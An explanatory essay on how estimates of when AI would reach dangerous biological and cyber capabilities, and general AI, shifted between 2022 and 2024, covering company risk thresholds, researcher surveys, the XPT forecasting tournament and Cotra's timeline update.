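# How estimates of the time to dangerous AI capabilities changed between 2022 and 2024, and why

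## What was being estimated, and by whom

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities estimate when AI systems will be able to help someone cause large-scale harm, for example by building a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. These systems are mostly large language models, general-purpose programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out tasks on their own. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers, forecasters and policymakers moved many of their estimates for powerful AI earlier. They also began to estimate when AI would become dangerous in two fields, biology and cyber operations.

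Forecasters often estimated the dates of different events. One could expect "dangerous AI" in 2025 and another in 2040 without disagreeing, if the first meant a model reaching a certain test score and the second meant an attack.

### Capability, uplift and threshold

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that would let someone cause large-scale harm. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, including cyber-offence and weapons acquisition. Cyber-offence covers finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, and making good decisions inside a network without getting caught. Weapons acquisition includes assembling a bioweapon with human assistance, or giving someone usable instructions for doing so.

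Shevlane and colleagues gave tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of what counts as large-scale. Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, gave the same damage figure but only thousands of deaths in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for when to strengthen its safeguards. An attack that killed 5,000 people would therefore meet only Anthropic's figure for deaths.

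Capability is also separate from behaviour. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still be able to answer them, and a user may trick it into doing so. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed assuming that someone will misuse a model, and treating it as highly dangerous if its abilities would then be enough to cause extreme harm.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other tools they already have, such as internet search. Its size depends on which other tools are included in the comparison. Anthropic measured against search engines and textbooks, and deliberately left out other companies' language models. To see why, suppose 5% of novices finish a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine, 15% with last year's chatbot and 17% with a new one. The new chatbot gives 12 percentage points of uplift over the search engine but only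 2 over last year's chatbot. If every developer measured against existing chatbots, each could call every release harmless while the total uplift over search engines kept growing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead set its baseline for biology by date, as unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or government specifies in advance as requiring stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), reaching a threshold means that risk would rise meaningfully if existing safeguards stayed the same, not that anyone expects an attack.

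### Four events behind one date

A "date of danger" can refer to any of these:

1. A model passes a test. Researchers give it questions or tasks and compare its score with a fixed mark or with human experts. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, covers the troubleshooting of virology experiments, and expert virologists supply the comparison.
2. A developer declares that a model has crossed a threshold. This is a decision by people at a company, who weigh test results and expert opinion and who usually have a product to release.
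3. A trial shows that the model helps people. The organisers give one group the model and another group only ordinary tools, and measure the difference.
4. Someone uses a model to cause harm.

The events need not come in this order. Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below that threshold. The date of such a precautionary designation is when the company could no longer rule out danger, which may be well before any trial finds uplift.

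Whether and when a capability will lead to harm is even harder to judge. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. The UK government's 2023 assessment *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* listed obstacles that would remain for anyone seeking a weapon with a chatbot's help: acquiring components, manufacturing equipment, and tacit knowledge, meaning skill learned through hands-on practice. It added that these barriers had been falling. So a forecaster could correctly predict when a model would have a capability and still see no attack for many years, or ever.

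### The company thresholds

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASL) on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. In 2023 it placed its model Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't raise the risk much, because they are too unreliable or provide too little that a search engine couldn't.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined four risk levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, with separate definitions for cyber operations and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place. The 2025 version sets thresholds only at High and Critical. In the table, a zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

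| Level and date of the text | Biology and related weapons | Cyber operations |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3, Anthropic, 19 September 2023 | Access to the model substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. | The same general wording applies. |
| ASL-3, Anthropic, 15 October 2024 | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. | No threshold; Anthropic keeps the risk under assessment. |
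| Medium, OpenAI, 18 December 2023 | The model gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. | The model makes operators much more productive at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast. |
| High, OpenAI, 18 December 2023 | The model enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or helps anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat. | The model finds and develops high-value exploits against hardened targets without human intervention, or carries out such operations from a detailed plan. |
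| Critical, OpenAI, 18 December 2023 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, enables anyone to create a known one, or does the full engineering or synthesis itself when connected to equipment. | The model develops working zero-day exploits of every severity across all software, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal. |
| High, OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | The model gives novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. |
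| Critical, OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. | The model develops working zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal. |

The labels stayed the same while their definitions changed, which matters when comparing forecasts. In 2023, a model that let anyone create a known biological threat was Critical, but the 2025 definition of Critical drops that clause. For cyber, "all software" became "many" critical systems, which looks like an easier threshold to meet. Going by the written definitions, someone who predicted in early 2024 that a model would be Critical in cyber by 2027 was predicting something harder than someone who used the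 same words in late 2025.

The meaning of ASL-3 also changed. In 2023 a model could also qualify as ASL-3, without any weapons-related capability, by succeeding at half of a set of tasks meant to show early signs of self-replication. The term then described both models and safeguards. Since October 2024 it has referred only to safeguards, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), so "an ASL-3 model" is now shorthand for a model that Anthropic runs under ASL-3 protections.

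A forecast about a threshold needs to include the date of the wording it uses, because companies can legitimately revise their definitions. OpenAI called its 2023 levels speculative when it published them, and Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

### Who makes the estimates

Surveys put the same question to many AI researchers. The best known, from the research group AI Impacts, ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents know the technology, but they have little reason to think hard about their answers because they cannot be rewarded for correct forecasts about years as distant as 2050.

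Tournaments require more work from participants, who answer fixed questions, read one another's reasons and revise their forecasts. Some participants are specialists, and others are superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. Organisers can reward accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years. For more distant dates, some have instead rewarded participants for predicting what others will answer, which may pull forecasts towards the group's view.

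Anyone can enter a forecast on a platform such as Metaculus and change it at any time, which makes platforms the best record of when opinion moved. Participants mainly earn a public track record. Their scores depend on how the platform resolves each question, which means ruling on whether the event happened, using criteria fixed beforehand. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore predicts the ruling, and for a question about "general AI", the ruling can depend more on the detailed criteria than on what most people mean by the phrase.

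Individuals also give dates in testimony, interviews and company documents, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did before a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. People in his position may have seen unreleased models and confidential test results, which is the best reason to listen to them. But they choose their own wording, and nobody tracks their accuracy. The head of an AI company also has mixed incentives, since a warning can build support for regulation or advertise the product's power, and a reassurance can keep regulators away. A company that ties a date to a commitment has somewhat more at stake. When Anthropic wrote in September 2023 that its ASL-3 constraints might become relevant "in the next year or two", it had promised to have the safeguards ready by the time that happened.

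Government analysts write intelligence assessments for ministers and officials. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) require analysts to resist pressure from policymakers and to build each judgement from a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. Agencies probably still have some incentive to err towards caution, because missing an attack is harder to justify than warning of one that never comes.

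### How to read a median year

Most of the surveys, tournaments and platforms report a median year, the year by which a forecaster, or a group's combined forecast, gives an event a 50% chance of having happened. Readers can easily mistake this for the year in which the forecaster expects the event. Suppose two forecasters at the start of 2023 both give 2040 as their median for some dangerous capability.

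| Chance that it has happened by the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 2% |
| 2030 | 35% | 10% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 60% | 95% |

Forecaster A thinks that current methods may be nearly enough, but that if they aren't, the wait could be very long. Forecaster B expects steady progress to get there in the late 2030s or later. A's probability for the next three years is ten times B's, a difference that matters to a government deciding whether to prepare now but can't be seen from their medians. A median can also stay the same when a forecast changes. After seeing a new model, B could raise the 2025 probability from 2% to 10% and still give a median of 2040.

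### The probability yardstick

Where a median year fixes the probability and gives a date, an intelligence assessment usually fixes the date and gives a probability, in words. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) ties those words to ranges:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to about 20% |
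| Unlikely | about 25% to about 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to about 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to about 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The scale uses words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure like 55% would look more precise than it is. The ranges leave gaps, and no term covers 50%, so no phrase on the scale corresponds to a median year.

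In its 2023 assessment of generative AI, the UK government judged it unlikely that the technology would fully automate computer hacking by 2025. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly one in four to one in three, though a casual reader would take it as a no.

Analysts rate their confidence separately from likelihood, as High, Moderate or Low, based on how sound the information and reasoning are and how quickly the situation is changing. A judgement of "unlikely" with low confidence could change a lot with the next piece of evidence.

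Even so, people interpret these phrases differently. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reported a quiz that asked people to put numbers on such phrases, and "realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of answers. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts use a wide variety of expressions, and may use some standard phrases differently from the official advice. It is safest to apply the ranges when a document prints the yardstick, as the 2023 assessment does.

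### The question that was missing in 2022

Almost nobody in 2022 asked when AI would become dangerous in biology or cyber operations. Questions that year were about general AI, or about catastrophe at some point in the century. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers cited by Shevlane and colleagues, 36% thought that AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The figure doesn't show whether respondents had 2030 or 2090 in mind, or whether they were thinking of a pathogen or something else.

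Part of the explanation is that the companies had not yet set their thresholds. Anthropic defined ASL-3 in September 2023, and OpenAI defined its four levels that December. As late as May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues observed that very few tests of AI models deliberately targeted risks on this scale. A forecaster in 2022 could not have estimated when a model would reach OpenAI's "High" level in biology, because that level had not been defined.

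The only estimates from 2022 are for general AI, so they are the only baseline for measuring how far opinion moved afterwards. But they are poor substitutes for estimates of when AI would become dangerous. HLMI requires machines to beat human workers at every task. OpenAI's High level in biology requires only that a model be of real use to a novice on one kind of project, which could happen decades earlier, so a researcher who answered "2060" to the HLMI question in 2022 had made no prediction about what a chatbot could teach a novice in 2025.

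## Estimates in 2022, before ChatGPT

In the months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers, the analyst Ajeya Cotra brought her well-known forecast forward by a decade, and 169 people debated catastrophic risks for four months in a forecasting tournament. Drug researchers also wrote about weapons that year, but they described what their software could already do and made no forecast.

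### The survey of AI researchers

Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It contacted about 4,271 of them, and 738 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives a median year of 2059 for high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts later revised this to 2060 after cleaning the data again, so both years are cited.

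Respondents were told to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, as with serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. HLMI would therefore have arrived once machines could do every job, even if no company had bought them yet.

AI Impacts calculated the 2059 estimate by combining respondents' answers, so no single respondent necessarily gave that year. Some respondents gave a probability for each of three set years, while others gave a year for each of three set probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that can have a long tail into the distant future, to each person's answers. It then averaged the curves with equal weight and found the year by which the average reached 50%.

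Two choices in the survey probably made the 2059 estimate earlier. The question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the estimate leaves out wars and other disasters that could delay AI. AI Impacts also left out its questions about the full automation of labour, a similar idea that had produced much later dates in its 2016 survey, and warned that the published date was therefore likely to be earlier than an overall estimate would be.

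The median date for HLMI moved only from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in the 2022 survey, even though GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that impressed many people in the field, came out between them in 2020. AI Impacts described the wait as about eight years shorter, 37 years rather than 45, but six of those years had passed between the surveys. Going by the 2022 survey, researchers as a group had barely changed their minds before ChatGPT, and the large revision came in the next survey.

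Respondents may also not have answered carefully. AI Impacts asked random subsets of them one of two questions about extinction. The median probability was 5% for AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, but 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI, although a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. AI Impacts suggested that chance differences between the subsets might explain this, or that the more specific story might have seemed more plausible. I put little weight on a difference of two or three years in a median from the same survey.

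### Cotra's update of August 2022

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In 2020 she had given a median estimate of about 2050 for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. In her "biological anchors" method, she used estimates of the human brain's computation to judge how much computing power training such a system would take, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much.

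In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published on 3 August 2022, Cotra (2022) moved her median estimate for transformative AI to 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The year by which she gave it a 10% chance moved from about 2032 to about 2026.

She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was that she now thought a less capable system would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research, because the automated researchers would then build the more capable system. For example, if human developers would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times faster would get there in one.

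Her second reason was that much cheaper training might be enough, because a system that mostly writes and tests code gets feedback quickly. She had thought that a transformative system would need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, which might require training examples that each last as long as a person takes to learn a skill. Such training would be very expensive. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a scaled-up successor to GPT-3 would suffice, and noted that scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

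Some evidence pointed to a later date. Research on DeepMind's Chinchilla model had shown that a model of a given size needs more training data than she had assumed. She was also surprised, less than four months before ChatGPT came out, that companies had not done more to commercialise language models, for example as assistants that write emails.

The most important of these reasons would have applied even if no laboratory had released anything between 2020 and 2022, so part of the ten-year shift came from rethinking what transformative AI requires rather than from watching AI improve. The argument also depends heavily on how much automated researchers would speed up the field. One reader objected that AI research is limited by computing power as well as by labour, so extra researchers might achieve much less than a tenfold speed-up.

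Other readers questioned why Cotra's numbers implied that the probability would rise by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one point a year in the following decade. She replied that spending on training was growing quickly from a low base and could not keep growing that fast, so the chance of a breakthrough would be concentrated in the years of rapid growth. She also called her numbers volatile and said that further significant changes would not surprise her.

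### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. Over four stages they made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and each team wrote up its main arguments. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons.

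For questions about years beyond 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, a method that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) had proposed for such questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast. They scored higher the more accurate these predictions were.

The method gives people a reason to think hard about a distant question, but it rewards them for predicting other forecasters' answers, and people who do that well may not be better at predicting the future. Superforecasters scored better than experts, and Hadshar attributes their lead entirely to being better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years,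 so their familiarity with each other's views could explain their lead.

#### The dates for advanced AI

The XPT question on "advanced AI" asked when a single system would meet four conditions:

- It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person.
- It answers questions well across many fields.
- It solves programming problems of the kind set in job interviews.
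- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

The medians and ranges come from Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

| Group | Number answering | 5% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 |

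The 14-year gap between the groups' medians looks small compared with ranges of 68 to 85 years. Only nine AI experts answered, so replacing one or two of them could have noticeably changed that group's median.

The superforecasters expected slower progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, even though the two groups gave almost the same date (2060 and 2059). The four XPT conditions are easier to meet than HLMI, because a system could meet all four and still be unable to nurse a patient or repair a roof, both of which HLMI includes.

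The conditions also made the date depend on what developers chose to build and test. One team pointed out that probably nobody would try to build a system with exactly these four abilities. Another worried that researchers might lose interest in *Montezuma's Revenge* and test their systems on a different game, so the question might not resolve even if the technology was ready.

The answers changed a lot with the definition. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AI that could cheaply substitute for human labour, or that transformed the world as much as such AI would. They gave a 3.8% chance to AI that pushed global economic output more than 15% above its previous record within a year. Yet the same group gave only a 3% chance of growth that fast from any cause by 2100, which should be at least as likely because it includes other causes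 and allows 30 more years. The AI experts were even less consistent, with 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. The survey ran until February 2023, so some of these answers came after ChatGPT's release, but that doesn't explain the contradiction.

#### What the participants argued about

Those who expected advanced AI soon pointed to the latest language models and to scaling laws, which describe the regular improvement of models as developers increase their size, data and computing power. If that pattern held, advanced AI might not require another theoretical breakthrough. They cited Gato, a DeepMind model that could perform many kinds of task, as evidence that one system could be general. They also noted that AI researchers had often reached milestones earlier than expected.

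The sceptics expected progress from current methods to stall. One team compared the problem to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the work had gone quickly and the rest had proved very hard. Others expected a shortage of training data, because most human behaviour has never been digitised, and some thought that developers could not keep increasing their spending at the recent rate. Past predictions also supported the sceptics, since people had been predicting human-like machines for about 75 years and many of them had been far too optimistic.

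One team summed up its disagreement as a choice between extrapolating the last year or two and taking the long view. Neither is obviously right, because extrapolating recent progress would often have been wrong in earlier decades, but a forecaster who always takes the long view will miss the one occasion when the trend continues.

The participants had also read other forecasts from that year. Hadshar quotes teams that cited the AI Impacts survey, Cotra's update and the Metaculus forecasts. At the end of October, the Metaculus forecasts were 2028 for a weak form of general AI and 2040 for a stronger one. The 2022 estimates were therefore not independent, so similar dates from different groups are weaker evidence than they seem.

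Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion. The superforecasters mostly converged with one another on the date of advanced AI. The spread of their median estimates shrank by 38%, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%.

### How the tournament's AI questions resolved

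By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, including four on AI performance. Three of the four were about scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). The fourth was about winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

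The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

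Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. One event that was given a 20% chance and then happened proves little, since a good forecaster should see one in five such events happen. Four unlikely outcomes in the same direction are stronger evidence of a mistake. But the questions were closely related, because the same improvements in language models helped with all of them, so it is fairer to count the four outcomes as one large mistake about the pace of AI. If the questions had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would turn out this way, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

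Over all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The experts also expected almost twice as much carbon capture as the superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high.

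In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI results may reflect some real insight into language models, but the same results would appear if specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field and AI happened to be the field that sped up.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants did not beat an algorithm that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that changed slowly, which such algorithms predict well. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

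On the four AI questions, informed people in 2022 underestimated how quickly language models would improve at mathematics, exams and reading. None of the questions tested whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The underestimates make it more plausible that the same people would also have underestimated dangerous capabilities if asked, but they don't show by how much.

### AI catastrophe by 2030

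The tournament asked participants to estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar reports a median of 0.01% by 2030 among superforecasters and 0.35% among AI experts. For a catastrophe by 2100, the medians were 2.13% and 12%, so the two groups were much closer in relative terms for 2100 than for 2030.

These figures cover every way AI might kill people on that scale, including by acting on its own, so they give little indication of when a model might first help someone make a weapon.

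The arguments were mostly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time and how it could do so much damage. Sceptics stressed the logistical difficulty of killing so many people, said humans would defend themselves, and expected AI to improve security as well as weaken it. Those more worried pointed to possible means such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

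The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. The misses on MATH and MMLU therefore do not show that the experts' 0.35% was the better estimate. The two groups disagreed less about practical priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

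The organisers kept a question about catastrophes from engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because their funders feared that discussing it might spread ideas useful to someone who wanted to cause harm. Participants answered it only in the survey afterwards, without the months of discussion, and the superforecasters' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 0.8%. The precaution was understandable, but it meant that the most thorough forecasting exercise of 2022 produced no debated estimate on the subject that would soon worry AI developers most.

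### The drug-discovery warning

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a short journal article by Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022), gave the clearest warning that year about AI and weapons. Urbina worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which used AI to propose new medicines. Its software normally helped researchers avoid molecules with dangerous side effects. The team wondered what would happen if it looked for toxic molecules instead.

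The software proposed 40,000 substances in less than six hours. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that might be toxic. Urbina was disturbed by how ordinary the work felt, since it closely resembled what the company did every day. Repurposing a tool built for medicine had taken only a small change, and other people had similar tools.

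The experiment produced only a list of designs, though. The software's predictions of toxicity could be wrong, and even if a prediction was right, someone would still have to make and deliver the substance to use it as a weapon. The experiment also involved specialists using a specialised chemistry program, so it did not measure how much a general chatbot could help a novice in chemistry or biology.

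The experiment raised concern but didn't indicate when AI would make an attack substantially easier. The software could already propose the molecules in 2022, so that step needed no forecast, and the experiment offered no evidence about how fast the later steps were getting easier. Estimating a date would have required measuring how much AI helped across the whole process, and repeating the measurement as the models improved.

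## How general AI timelines shortened from 2022 to 2024

In October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, AI Impacts repeated its survey of AI researchers. The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the summer 2022 survey. In the next survey, in December 2024, the date was another five years earlier. Forecasters on Metaculus also expected general AI sooner, as did Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known researchers in the field.

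### The survey of October 2023

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues. They believe it was the largest survey of AI researchers to that point. AI Impacts found 18,459 working email addresses, so the response rate was 15%. It offered each respondent $50, and the survey took a median of about 16 minutes.

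Most questions went to random subsets of the respondents. The HLMI question received 1,714 usable answers. Another 774 people gave dates for the full automation of labour, when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the combined forecasts, with the number of years from each survey in brackets.

| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Fall in the wait |
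|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2029 (7 years) | 2027 (4 years) | 43% |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2060 (38 years) | 2047 (24 years) | 37% |
| Full automation, 10% chance | 2050 (28 years) | 2037 (14 years) | 50% |
| Full automation, 50% chance | 2164 (142 years) | 2116 (93 years) | 35% |

The predicted dates moved earlier by 2 to 48 years, but each predicted wait shrank by between a third and a half. Cutting every wait by a third moves a distant date much further than a near one, so the 2-year and 13-year shifts for HLMI may reflect a similar change in opinion.

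In October 2023, the researchers as a group gave a 10% chance that HLMI, meaning machines able to beat human workers at every task, would arrive by 2027, about four years away. The 2016 survey had put the 10% date at 2025, so the early end of the forecast was two years later in 2023 than in 2016.

The shift between 2022 and 2023 is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested the difference among respondents who gave a year for each preset probability, and found p-values of 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.0052 for full automation. However, AI Impacts didn't follow a fixed group of people across the surveys, so the results show that opinion in the field moved but not which researchers changed their minds.

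### What the combined date means

As in 2022, AI Impacts fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 90%, a 40% and a 20% chance of arriving by 2047. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the group's 50% date, although only one of the three thinks HLMI is more likely than not by then. A confident minority can therefore make the combined date much earlier. People who answer "never" make it later, and AI Impacts counted their answer as a wait of 100 million years.

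The average also doesn't show how much people disagreed. Individual answers in 2023 still covered a very wide range. The 2023 forecast has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one, but Grace and colleagues attribute this entirely to the larger sample rather than to growing agreement.

Some respondents evidently struggled with the format. In 2023, 196 of them gave probabilities that fell over time, which is inconsistent because HLMI can't be less likely to have arrived by 2043 than by 2033. AI Impacts removed those answers.

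### How much the wording mattered

AI Impacts again asked half the respondents for years and the other half for probabilities. Those asked for years put the 50% point 17 years away, around 2040, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, around 2057.

AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the difference almost certainly comes from the question format. It is also larger than the 13-year shift that made the survey well known. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they do not know which format is more accurate, and they gave the two equal weight. I therefore read 2047 as a compromise between 2040 and 2057.

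The format can't explain the shift, because AI Impacts used both formats in 2022 too. Even the longer of the two estimated waits in 2023 was shorter than the combined wait in 2022. We can be fairly confident that the researchers moved towards earlier dates, but much less confident about which dates they believed.

The gap between the forecasts for the two definitions of human-level AI is even harder to explain. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too, yet the 50% date for full automation was 69 years later than the date for HLMI. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than 60 years.

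Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they list several possibilities. AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group had to think about particular jobs first, including one they expected to be among the last machines could do, and this may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have associated occupations with physical work, or may have estimated when employers would use the machines, despite being told to consider only what was feasible.

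The group also expected the job of AI researcher to be automated fairly late, with a 50% date after those for a surgeon's job and for HLMI itself. They seem to have shortened their timelines without accepting the main argument behind Cotra's update, that AI would automate machine-learning research early. When AI Impacts asked whether AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, the median answer was "about even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

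AI Impacts also estimated a date by asking people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it, and assuming that progress would continue at the same rate. The median result was 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation, so it gives some support to the earlier date.

### Whom AI Impacts asked

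In 2023 AI Impacts added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* to the two conferences it had sampled in 2022. If authors at the added venues had been more optimistic about AI, the 50% date could have moved without anyone changing their mind.

That doesn't seem to have happened. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at one of the original conferences, and their 50% date for HLMI differed from everyone else's by about three months. For full automation, the difference was about six years, which is small compared with the 48-year shift.

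Respondents who studied as undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the rest, a gap almost as large as the one between the two surveys. Respondents' citation counts and time in the field had no significant effect on the date they expected.

Some groups were less likely to respond. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and nonrespondents and found that people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. This could matter for forecasts of AI because staff at the leading companies can see models before their release.

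Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive. Enthusiasts for the subject are therefore unlikely to have made up most of the respondents, but most people were answering a very hard question without much preparation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential, and that no expert can have a track record in predicting general AI.

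### The smaller change on concrete tasks

AI Impacts also asked when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a good high-school history essay or building a website that handles payments. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, even if it chose not to. Each respondent considered four tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates.

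For the 32 tasks that were also in the 2022 survey, the 50% dates moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had moved later since then, even though the date for HLMI had moved 14 years earlier.

The expected dates for tasks moved less than the date for HLMI partly because they were already closer, and a task expected in 2030 could not move 13 years earlier. More than a year also passed between the surveys, so a date one year earlier means a wait about two years shorter. If a task's date moved from 2032 to 2031, the wait fell from ten years to eight, or by 20%, which is still less than the 37% fall for HLMI.

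The method could also have made some dates later. AI Impacts kept all the tasks from 2016, including any that AI could already do, and asked how long each would take. A gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so the combined date for a task is always in the future, even if AI has already done it. Such a date will tend to get later with each survey. I suspect this explains some of the dates that moved later, though probably not all of them.

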